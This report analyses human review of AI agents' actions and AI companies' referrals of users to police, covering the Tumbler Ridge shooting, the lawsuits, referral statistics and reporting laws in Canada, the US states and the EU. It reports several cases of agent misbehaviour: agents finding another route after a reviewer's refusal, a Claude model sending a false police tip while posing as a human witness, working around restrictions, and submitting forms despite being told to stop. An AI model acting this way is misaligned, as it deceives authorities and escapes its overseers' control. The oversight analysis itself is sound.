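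Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect on users with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. Of the other 720, the reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. After the refusals, the agent found another way in four cases and asked the user in three. Users would need more than three hours to answer 720 requests at 16 seconds each, the median for conventional requests in Hossain and colleagues' study. Three requests with the fuller display, at 33 seconds each, would take under two minutes. The best argument for asking less often is that people have time to examine three requests properly. The drawback is that nobody examines the 713 approved actions, even if one of them is dangerous.

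### When agents outpace people

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) argues that human review becomes a formality when agents produce more than people can follow. At 16 seconds per request, five agents that each ask once a minute create 80 seconds of review every minute. One person can't keep up with that, so either the agents wait or the user stops reading the requests.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that oversight wears down the overseer's skills. It draws on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: operators of a more capable system get less practice and are less ready when it fails. Approvals can also become training data. If developers treat a tired user's approval as a sign of good work, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to approve, which would make careful review even rarer.

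One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The paper replies that an agent acts on a person's behalf, unlike a search engine, which returns results for the person to judge. The evidence for lasting harm to skills is still thin, and much of it comes from other kinds of automation or from people writing essays with AI. The argument about volume is much stronger because it depends only on how often requests arrive and how long they take to read.

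The paper recommends automatic checks, batches, breaks and rotation between tasks. It also suggests that missing a planted error could trigger a break, and acknowledges that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. These proposals are largely compatible with the case for fewer, better-chosen requests. It is uncertain whether someone who sees three requests a day will stay practised enough to judge them. Anthropic's testers did badly with many requests, but that study didn't include a group that received only a few.

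### Who holds the records

Anthropic argues that regulators should not require human approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its experiment with testers supports that position, but Anthropic also sells the agents, and it published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default. Developers hold most of the records of what users approve, and they choose which figures to release. The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less attentive, or that Claude Code stopped asking about some of the actions they used to refuse.

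Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack its agents with hidden instructions, and none of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. That result is easy to misread, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against its latest models without auto mode, which left the classifier almost nothing to catch. Outside researchers also tested auto mode with AmPermBench, which *SteerBench-Work* (2026) describes, on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks involving 253 actions that change something. These are a harder test of whether the classifier can tell what the user has authorised.

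Only the developer can test ordinary users this way, by planting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request in a real session. Developers could do this regularly and publish the share of these imitations that users refuse, broken down by how many requests each user had already seen that day.

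## When AI companies and agents contacted the police, and when they did not

A reviewer who has to decide whether to report a chatbot's user to the police has less information than someone approving a coding agent's command, who usually knows the project and can open the files. The reviewer knows only what a stranger has typed, and rarely finds out whether the decision was right.

### Tumbler Ridge

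Over several days in June 2025, a user in British Columbia described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's systems flagged the account, and about a dozen employees discussed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Some saw the messages as a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. The managers decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account instead. On 10 February 2026 the user, aged 18, killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, five of them students at the secondary school, and wounded at least 25. She died at the scene, apparently by suicide. OpenAI contacted the police after it learned of the attack.

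A more sensitive detector would probably have made no difference, because the detector had flagged the messages and people had read them. OpenAI made no referral because of its threshold. It told the Wall Street Journal that a referral required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", and that the account had not met this standard. The attack came more than seven months after the ban, so the imminence requirement, read literally, would have ruled out a referral even for a finished plan to attack in February.

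The ban also made it harder for OpenAI to gather more evidence, because it closed the account the company was watching. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company found the second account only after the police had named the shooter.

In late February Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canadian ministers that the company had loosened its criteria "several months ago" and would now refer the account to the police. If so, the change probably came before the shooting, and OpenAI evidently did not apply the new criteria to the account it had already banned. The company did not answer when Global News asked for the exact date. OpenAI will find old cases that meet the new criteria only if someone rereads them, and Canada's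 AI minister, Evan Solomon, has since asked the company to do that, according to CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026). The number of old cases that now qualify would show how far the threshold has moved.

O'Leary's statement is weak evidence that the new criteria work, because everyone at OpenAI knew by then what the user had done. A better test would mix the June 2025 conversation with similar ones and give them to reviewers who don't know which user carried out an attack.

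### The lawsuits

British Columbia and the local school district sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. They allege negligence, product liability, and aiding and abetting a mass shooting, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. The province wants OpenAI to pay for a new secondary school, among other things. Sharma (2026) points out in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has tested any of the claims or ever applied a duty to warn the police to an AI company.

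Survivors and witnesses are suing separately. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that the province's premier, David Eby, blames 30 of these lawsuits on OpenAI, which he says walked away from mediation. Eby also wants every company to use the same minimum threshold. Canada's Bill C-34 has since brought that question before parliament.

The province alleges that one phone call to the police could have prevented the attack. That depends on what OpenAI would have told the police and what officers would have done. Outsiders can't judge what OpenAI could have reported, because the company has not published the conversation and, according to the province's attorney general, has refused to show it to provincial officials.

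On the second, an attack in Southport, England, is a reason for caution. Axel Rudakubana murdered three girls at a dance class there in July 2024, after he had been referred three times to Prevent, the government's anti-terror programme. A public inquiry found that he "could and should have been" stopped, according to LBC's *Police would be 'inundated' if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. B in the threshold formula is therefore the harm of an attack multiplied by the chance that the authorities act on the report and prevent the attack. That chance is well below one, but B would still be very large for an attack on this scale.

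### How a flag becomes a referral

OpenAI looks for conversations that may break its rules using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and tools that match known files. Staff who review a flagged conversation also consider the user's earlier behaviour. Only a small subset of cases reaches the closer investigation that can lead to a referral. A ban is meant to cover the user's other accounts too. Mental health and behavioural experts advise on difficult cases. Brian Fishman, who leads OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, told the Southport inquiry in November 2026 that experts in the legal team make the judgement calls, according to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*.

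The published standard has changed less than OpenAI's account of its new criteria might suggest. In August 2025 the company wrote that it might go to the police over "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in Al-Sibai's *OpenAI Says It's Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations*. The April 2026 version drops the words "serious physical" but still requires the risk to be both imminent and credible. The main change is that reviewers may infer more, since a user no longer has to mention a target, a weapon and a date. The standard doesn't tie any of these words to a probability, so one reviewer might call a threat credible at 5% and another at 50%, and both would be following the rule. After the shooting, Solomon said that Canadians deserved more clarity about how OpenAI applies its thresholds, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

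### Parents and trusted contacts

A company can also contact a user's parents or someone the user has chosen. Besides the notices about acute distress, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get one when the teenager breaks ChatGPT's rules on violent threats, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. In October 2026 OpenAI said it would also tell parents if it paused a teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence. In April 2026 it announced a "trusted contact" for adults, someone the user chooses in advance and OpenAI may notify if the user seems to need support.

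These notices can have a lower threshold than a call to the police. A parent may already know that a teenager is writing a crime story, and can ask if not. A false alarm leads to an awkward conversation instead of a police visit. The difference may matter even more for suicidal users. In August 2025 OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy, and Al-Sibai argues that police welfare checks often make things worse for a person in crisis.

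But Common Sense Media, a non-profit, found in October 2026 that ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late or not at all about conversations on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. Linking accounts and naming a contact also require some cooperation from the user. An adult who is planning an attack has no reason to name a trusted contact, so the feature can do little about cases like Tumbler Ridge.

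### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or more than two a day. It announced the figure in a post on 30 October, which Rijo (2026) examined in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The post did not give the number of users or conversations behind the referrals, the countries or agencies that received them, how many led to arrests or charges, or the total for any earlier quarter. It also left out how many cases reviewers considered and dropped, and how many referrals turned out to be mistaken.

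Without those numbers, nobody can say whether 200 referrals is too many or too few. If reviewers investigated 400 serious cases, they referred half of them, but if they investigated 40,000, they referred 0.5%, which implies a far stricter threshold. The total may have doubled or fallen since OpenAI loosened its criteria.

The companies' regular transparency reports count requests from governments, not the referrals the companies make. OpenAI lists 28 emergency requests for the first half of 2026, up from ten in the previous half-year, when it disclosed data in response to one. Anthropic's report for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests from law enforcement and omits the company's own referrals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early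 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referral counts by country.

OpenAI linked to two news stories as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots. One, which cites the BBC, is about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. He is accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son.

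His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. That would be a serious omission whether or not he is guilty, because the replies could show that he was writing a story with ChatGPT, that the chatbot had brought up the subject, or that it had tried to talk him out of a real plan. OpenAI's reviewers judge a flagged message in the context of the whole conversation, so if the lawyer is right, the Brazilian investigators had less context than the company did.

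The case can't be one of the 200 either. Counting back 54 days from his release puts the arrest at about 20 June, before the quarter began.

### How the reported cases ended

Anthropic's process looks much like OpenAI's. According to a Florida arrest report described in *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026), software looks for key phrases and threatening content, and a human team reviews severe cases and can report them to law enforcement. Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. This wording is broader than OpenAI's because it includes property and doesn't require the harm to be imminent. However, the policy only covers what Anthropic may do and gives little information about how often it makes such reports.

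Tom's Hardware counts at least three conversations with Claude that reached the police between August and early October 2026:

- On 11 August a user in San Antonio, Texas, asked about a shooting at a nearby elementary school. The FBI alerted the local police, who arrested a 22-year-old man on a felony charge of making a terroristic threat. Tom's Hardware does not report who alerted the FBI.
- On 14 August a user in San Francisco threatened Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle. Anthropic notified the police, who did not arrest the user.
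- On 26 September a woman in Lee County, Florida, allegedly wrote that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office, and the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's reviewers reported her. She was facing a felony charge by 30 September, and later said that she uses AI like a diary.

In OpenAI's best-documented case, Darren Zhou, also in Florida, wrote to ChatGPT in March 2026 about killing his ex-girlfriend, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. He pleaded guilty in August to charges that included written threats to kill, and received eight years' probation.

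The outcomes don't show which reports were correct warnings of an attack and which were false alarms. Zhou and the woman in Lee County faced charges under the same Florida statute, which punishes the threat itself. A conviction confirms that a user wrote the words, which the reviewers already knew, but not that an attack would have followed. The lack of an arrest in San Francisco doesn't show that the user was harmless, either.

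The statute behind the Lee County charge covers threats sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". If the woman thought of the chat as a diary, the people most likely to view it were Anthropic's reviewers, so a court may have to decide whether a private note can count as a threat because a company monitors it.

### A tip that no person approved

The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026 went through none of these steps, and the model wrote as if it were a human witness. When a company makes a referral, the police know who sent it and can ask the company for the rest of the conversation. With this tip, the police had no one to call, because the model had left the optional name and contact fields blank even though its message asked them to get in touch.

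Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports another flaw in the tip, which mentioned someone "matching the description" although the web page did not describe a suspect. A careful detective would have noticed both flaws. But frightened human witnesses also leave vague and anonymous tips, so without the website's spam filter, the detective could not safely have ignored this one.

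Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though the company says this view may change. Knowing whether the model meant to deceive is useful for retraining it but makes no difference to whoever receives the tip. The police objected that an AI system had presented invented information as though it came from a person with knowledge of a murder.

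They also called the delay unacceptable. If the tip had reached detectives, they could have spent 81 days on a false lead before hearing from Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't withdraw the tip earlier because it didn't know about it, whereas a reviewer who regrets a referral can phone the police the next morning.

*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the tip along with other incidents and attributes most of them to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. That explanation doesn't fit the Philadelphia case well, because nothing in the instructions ruled out submitting forms. But a clearer instruction might not have prevented the tip. In another test, the same model was told to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because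 it expected one more confirmation page.

A technical block is safer than an instruction because it doesn't rely on the model to recognise the last step. Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is satisfied with its security and monitoring. It has also introduced measures that detect and prevent such actions, and they stopped every reported case in the company's tests. Because Anthropic already knew about these cases, the result is only modest evidence that the measures would stop a new one.

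Requiring human approval also limits the number of referrals. OpenAI's staff send about two a day, whereas an agent that fills in forms could send thousands overnight. But human approval doesn't guarantee a correct decision. In the Tumbler Ridge case, people read the messages, argued about them and decided not to call the police.

### Why known cases cannot set a threshold

OpenAI's threshold seems to have been too high in light of Tumbler Ridge, but confirming that would require knowing how many other users had written similar things and never hurt anyone.

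Suppose a police visit to a harmless user does 1 unit of harm, including the officers' time, and reporting a real attacker does 1,000 units of good on average, allowing for the chance that the police fail to prevent the attack. Reporting is then worthwhile if more than about one in 1,000 users who write such messages would go on to attack. If 100 users had written much the same as the Tumbler Ridge shooter and only she attacked, OpenAI should have reported all 100, but if 10,000 had, it should have reported none of them on that evidence alone. The lawsuits and news stories cover the one attacker but don't give the number of users who wrote similar messages.

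Missed attacks become public because people die, families sue and governments hold inquiries. When reviewers rightly decide not to report a harmless user, the user never learns of it, so no journalist can write about the decision. Some wrong referrals become public, since an arrest may reach the news, but a brief police visit usually doesn't. A company that adjusts its threshold in response to publicity will therefore tend to lower it, whatever the right level is. Successful referrals are also hard to recognise, because once the police have stepped in, nobody can find out what the user would have done.

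The Southport inquiry considered a list of more than 30 attacks and plots, with over 70 deaths in total, in which the perpetrators had allegedly used AI. Fishman replied that the number was unsurprising because ChatGPT is by far the most widely used chatbot. His reply is self-interested but statistically fair. A list of attackers can show what they asked, but not how many other people asked the same questions out of curiosity, for a novel or for a security job. When attackers are as rare as in the earlier base-rate example, nearly all the users flagged by a low threshold will be these other people.

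Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, warned in March 2026 that OpenAI's stricter reporting would wrongly flag more users. He told CityNews that automatic reports of child abuse images had implicated parents who photographed their child in the bath, and that innocent people had struggled to get their names off no-fly lists. Such harms can last long after the mistake, so 1 unit for a needless police visit may be far too low. At 10 units, the threshold in the calculation above rises to about 1%. Leyton-Brown doesn't oppose monitoring, but he thinks companies need a separate system for it because a chatbot only carries on the conversation, without forming an opinion of the user as a psychiatrist does of a patient.

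Police capacity is another limit. Alexander Rawle, YouTube's head of UK public policy, told the Southport inquiry that the authorities would be "inundated" if the company reported every piece of hate speech it removes. The inquiry's barrister was sceptical, and YouTube has an obvious interest in not sending the reports. But Rawle's point about volume is sound, and it also applies to a company that reports every violent fantasy to avoid a lawsuit.

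A better detector could reduce wrong flags without missing more attacks, but developers first need a way to tell that it is better. In early tests, an OpenAI classifier for child abuse images flagged 48% fewer images and found the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. Each flag was therefore about twice as likely to be right. The testers could measure this because a trained reviewer can decide what an image shows. Developers cannot check a detector of future attackers the same way, because no reviewer can tell from a conversation whether its author will attack someone next year.

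The closest substitute would be to take a random sample of users who fell just short of a referral and check some years later how many had committed serious violence. The sample would have to be very large, since even if one user in 1,000 were an attacker, a sample of 1,000 would have more than a one in three chance of containing no attackers. The company would also have to match its users against criminal records, which could mean giving the police the names of people it had decided not to report.

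## Legal thresholds and deadlines for reporting

OpenAI used its own threshold when it decided not to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. A law could set that threshold instead, but most of the new chatbot rules only require a company to contact the user. The table compares these rules with other reporting duties.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | Who decides | How fast |
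|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Bill C-34, crisis intervention | In committee | A user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or seriously hurt someone | The company's system | Immediately |
| Canada, Bill C-34, police guidelines | Not yet written | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury to another person | The company | Not yet set |
| California, PAUSE Act | Apparently lapsed | A second "credible crisis expression" within 72 hours | A detector starts the pause and a person ends it | Pause at once, no deadline for review |
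| California, SB 1119 | Applies from July 2027 | A credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child | The company | As soon as practicable, if it notifies a parent |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Applies from January 2027 | Words clearly showing a risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence | The company's system | On detection |
| Rhode Island, S 2195 | Applies from January 2027 | Possible suicidal thoughts, self-harm or physical harm to others | The company's system | As soon as detected |
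| US duty to report child abuse material | In force | Actual knowledge of apparent abuse material | The platform | As soon as reasonably possible |
| EU Digital Services Act, article 18 | In force | Suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | The hosting service | Promptly |
| California, SB 53 | In force | A critical safety incident | The AI developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |
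| EU AI Act, article 73 | Adopted in 2024 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | The provider | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure |

None of these rules caps the number of alarms or reports. The legal texts set out what a company must do but can't show whether doing it prevents harm, and most of the chatbot rules are too new to have produced any results.

### Canada's Bill C-34

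The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that the bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee in early December and was likely to be amended. It still has to pass the Commons and the Senate. The law firm Torys, in its summary *Bill C-34* (2026), expects a long wait even after that, because the government must first set up a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and publish draft regulations for comment.

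Section 51 of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) requires a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot must then direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is available at that moment and lets the user talk to a human being. The threat need not be credible or imminent. This low threshold makes sense because the step only slightly inconveniences a harmless user. The human being works for the crisis service, so false alarms won't fill a review queue at the company, though some may reach the crisis line.

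Under section 58, each chatbot company must file a digital safety plan that describes "the criteria and processes, if any" by which it decides whether to notify the RCMP (the national police) or another police force about a risk of death or serious injury. The plan must also give the number of notifications, the agencies that received them and the circumstances of each. Because of the words "if any", a company without criteria can comply by stating that it has none.

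Under section 17, the Commission must also issue guidelines on when a company "should" notify the RCMP, what information to include and how to send it. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. In Canadian law, this standard requires only a reasonable possibility, which is less than the probability required for reasonable grounds to believe. The risk need not be imminent, so messages written months before an attack could qualify. The Commission could still recommend notification in narrower circumstances, since section 18 requires it to consider freedom of expression and privacy.

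### Disclosing a threshold or imposing one

A duty to disclose lets each company set its own threshold. If one company refers users it considers 1% likely to attack and another waits until it is 50% sure, both comply with section 58 as long as they describe their criteria. An imposed threshold would force at least one of them to change, and would let the regulator punish a company that failed to report.

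Disclosure can still affect what companies do. After an attack, journalists and victims' lawyers could compare a company's decision with its published criteria. That gives the company a reason to follow the criteria, but also to keep them vague. The guidelines could have a stronger effect. Section 17 does not make it an offence to ignore them, but a court hearing a negligence case might treat them as the standard a careful company would meet.

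Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime involving a threat to life or safety. The article was written for services that store users' content, such as social networks, and it is less clear how it applies to conversations with a chatbot.

Canadians would learn less from the digital safety plans than the Commission would. The public version must leave out the circumstances of police notifications, and section 61 forbids companies to show them to researchers accredited by the Commission, although those researchers could obtain other company data. The public version may also omit confidential technical information, which could include the score at which a detector flags a conversation. Companies don't have to include counts of dropped cases or mistaken referrals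 in the plans, and OpenAI also left these out of its announcement.

A different part of C-34 does filter complaints to the Commission. Before complaining about child abuse material or an intimate image posted without consent, a person must try to resolve the matter with the platform. The Commission must dismiss complaints that are trivial or made in bad faith, and those that duplicate an earlier complaint and need no further assessment. These rules amount to an escalation chain with deduplication, but they don't apply to police notifications.

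### A pause that waits for a reviewer

California's PAUSE Act would have required a person to review some conversations before they could continue. GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), which tracks the bill and reproduces its text, reports that the bill passed the Assembly but that its author had three Senate committee hearings cancelled in June 2026. The legislative session ended on 31 August, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, so the bill appears to have lapsed.

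California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) describes a bill that defined a "credible crisis expression" as a statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others, judged from context and not from keywords alone. After the first such statement, the chatbot would have to warn the user and offer a link to the 988 crisis line. A second within 72 hours would pause the chat until a human moderator had reviewed it. The bill did not dictate the outcome of that review. The moderator could end the pause, suspend the account or notify someone, depending on the company's policy, and would have to record the reasons.

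Requiring two statements before a chat is paused helps prevent false alarms, but it works well only if the detector's errors are independent. Suppose 3 million Californians use a chatbot over three days, and 3,000 of them express a real intention to harm themselves or others at least twice. The detector catches 90% of these users both times, so 2,700 pauses are justified. Suppose it also wrongly flags 1% of the other users, about 30,000 people. If a second wrong flag were independent of the first and equally rare, only about 300 of them would have their chats paused, and 90% of all pauses would be justified. But a user who is writing a crime novel will probably write another violent scene the next day. If half of the wrongly flagged users are flagged again, about 15,000 pauses are needless and only 15% of all pauses are justified.

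Moderators then have about 17,700 cases to review in three days, or 246 an hour. At 10 minutes each, including the written reasons, these cases keep 41 moderators busy day and night. With 45 on duty, the M/M/c formula gives an average wait of about a minute. But if traffic is one and a half times the average for four hours every evening, 369 cases arrive each hour and the moderators can handle only 270. By the end of the four hours, almost 400 users are waiting, about 60 of them in a real crisis, and the last to arrive will wait nearly an hour and a half if moderators take cases in order of arrival.

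Such numbers are plausible for a large company. California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1988* (2026) cites OpenAI data suggesting that about 560,000 of its weekly users may show signs of psychosis or mania, although this group is not the same as users who threaten harm. The committee considered the cost to courts and the public health department, but not the cost of moderators.

During the pause, the chatbot would keep showing the user the link to the crisis line. The bill also cites research on crisis counselling, without naming any studies, as evidence that a pause can interrupt rumination and reduce impulsive behaviour. But some people find it easier to type to a machine than to phone a stranger, and the pause would end the only conversation they were willing to have. They could also open another company's chatbot, which would have no record of what they had written to the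 first.

The required warning might make detection harder. Users would learn from it that a second such statement will stop the chat, so those who want to keep talking would have a reason to hide how they feel. Companies would have a reason to make the detector very sensitive, because a needless pause would break no rule, but an injured person could sue for at least $1,000 per violation if a company broke the rules.

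An earlier version of the bill set the pause at 20 minutes. That limited the wait, but it could also return a suicidal user to the chatbot before anyone had looked at the conversation. The April 2026 amendment removed the time limit, which eliminated that risk but left the wait open-ended. It might be better to set a deadline for the review and, if no moderator meets it, offer to connect the user directly to a crisis counsellor.

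### State laws that start with the user

Twelve US states had enacted laws on companion chatbots by mid-2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). All of them require a response to suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but only Connecticut's and Rhode Island's also cover threats to others.

Connecticut enacted its law on 27 May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut signs comprehensive AI bill into law*. The official analysis of the bill, the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), describes a protocol for detecting words that clearly show a risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent physical violence. The chatbot must refer the user to mental health resources and, if it detects such words again, also to services that meet clinical standards. The analysis does not mention human review or reports to the police.

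Rhode Island's threshold is lower than Connecticut's. Rhode Island General Assembly's *S 2195 Substitute A* (2026) covers "possible physical harm to others" and requires a referral to a crisis service as soon as the system detects it. A vague remark about getting revenge on a boss one day might count in Rhode Island but not in Connecticut. An earlier version, Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 7350* (2026), also covered possible financial harm, so it could have referred people who wrote about cheating a business partner to a suicide hotline.

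Companies must report to Rhode Island's attorney general every year from July 2027, according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026). Under the substitute version of the bill, the reports include how often the companies' protocols were activated. These counts, like the totals for child abuse reports, will be hard to interpret unless companies also report how many activations were correct.

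California's SB 1119, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, adds parents as recipients. Under the enacted text, given in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that determines there is a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. A company that provides the crisis connection does not have to tell any parent, and it must not tell a parent if that could put the child in serious danger. The duty begins only once the company has made this determination, and the law sets no deadline for making it. OpenAI publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

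### Duties to report and limits on calling

US law requires a platform to report child sexual abuse material "as soon as reasonably possible" after gaining actual knowledge of it, but federal law doesn't require the platform to search for it. Since 2024, a platform with at least 100 million monthly users has faced a fine of up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure to report, and up to $1 million for a later one. The law sets no penalty for reports that police cannot use, and tip lines already receive many of them.

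The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans the use of an automatic dialler or an artificial or recorded voice to call 911 or the emergency lines of hospitals, police and fire services, except for emergency purposes. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that AI-generated voices count as artificial. An AI agent may therefore use such a voice when calling 911 to report a fire, but not to test a script.

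The exemption depends on the purpose of the call and sets no minimum probability of an emergency, so it is uncertain how a court would treat an agent that honestly mistook steam for smoke. The law also doesn't limit the number of emergency calls, so it wouldn't stop thousands of agents from reporting the same fire. It covers only telephone contact, and the false tip in Philadelphia was sent through a web form.

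### Incidents and human oversight

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The definition doesn't cover a user who threatens violence, so the law would not have required a report about the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

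Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as some used in medicine, recruitment or policing. The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died, or two days if critical infrastructure has been seriously and irreversibly disrupted. The provider may send an incomplete report first and the details later, which reduces the conflict between reporting quickly and waiting for better evidence. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 for many uses.

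Under both laws, the reporting deadline runs from when the company learns of an incident. The Philadelphia tip would not have met either law's definition of an incident, but it shows the weakness of that approach. Anthropic told the police nine days after it found the tip, so a 15-day limit from discovery would have allowed the whole 81-day delay. Shortening the delay would have required a duty to monitor what the model was sending.

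Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it, and must be aware of the tendency to trust it too much. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article sets no limit on how many alarms one overseer may handle, so a regulator could argue that someone with 500 alarms a shift is not overseeing the system effectively, but would need evidence.

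### Should companies have to tell the police?

One argument for mandatory reporting is that it would protect people before an attack. MediaPolicy.ca makes this case for C-34 as a whole, contrasting public regulation with lawsuits that parents can bring only after a child has been harmed. A common mandatory threshold would also stop dangerous users from choosing the company that reports least, and stop companies from staying silent to avoid embarrassment. But if the threshold were wrong, every company would make the same mistake, which is a reason to put the exact threshold in guidelines that a regulator can revise.

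In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) objects that C-34 leaves dozens of key issues to future regulations, and doubts one MP's claim that settling them all would have taken a 1,500-page bill. He is mainly criticizing the ban on social media accounts for children under 16, but the objection also applies to the police guidelines, because Parliament would vote before anyone knew when companies should call the police. Parliament could partly address this objection by requiring human review before every referral and leaving the finer details to the Commission.

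The privacy objection is that a company can't report threats without reading what people write. The ACLU of Rhode Island, a civil liberties group, supported the aim of that state's law, but its *AI Companions (H 7350Aam, S 2195Aam)* (2026) urged caution about any protocol that would require continued monitoring of conversations or keeping logs of them. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* points to two safeguards. The bill excludes private messaging, and it doesn't require companies to monitor all harmful content proactively. But the private messaging exclusion, in section 11, applies to social media and other online services, not to chatbots. To interrupt immediately under section 51, a chatbot also needs software that checks every message for signs of a crisis.

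A chatbot has to process every message to answer it, and companies such as OpenAI already scan conversations. Supporters can use these facts as a good defence of making companies disclose their criteria, which requires no additional scanning. They are a weaker defence of mandatory reports, because a report can expose the user to the police in a way that processing a message does not. In the United States, a duty to search could also make the resulting evidence unusable in court, which is why NCMEC avoids telling platforms what to look for.

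Another objection is that penalties lead companies to report too much. Suppose a law fined a company $20 million for failing to report a user who later attacked someone, and each report cost $200 in staff time. The company would save money by reporting every user with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of attacking. In the earlier example of police visits, reporting was worthwhile only above 1 in 1,000.

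Dehaas makes a similar argument about the removal of posts in *The Safe Social Media Act is a threat to free speech*. He cites a study of comments that disappeared from certain Facebook pages in Germany after the EU's Digital Services Act took effect. The study found that 99.7% of them were legal. This figure doesn't show that fines caused the removals, since platforms and page owners also delete legal spam and insults. A comparison with the period before the law would be better evidence. Dehaas's reasoning about incentives is still sound, and it applies even more strongly to reports, because a company loses little when the police visit a harmless user.

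Lawmakers could weaken that incentive by penalising companies for lacking a proper review process rather than for each attacker they miss. They could also require companies to record how their referrals turned out, and charge them for reports that omit information they have. Companies would then have less reason to report users whom their reviewers considered harmless, although victims' families could still sue over a missed attack.
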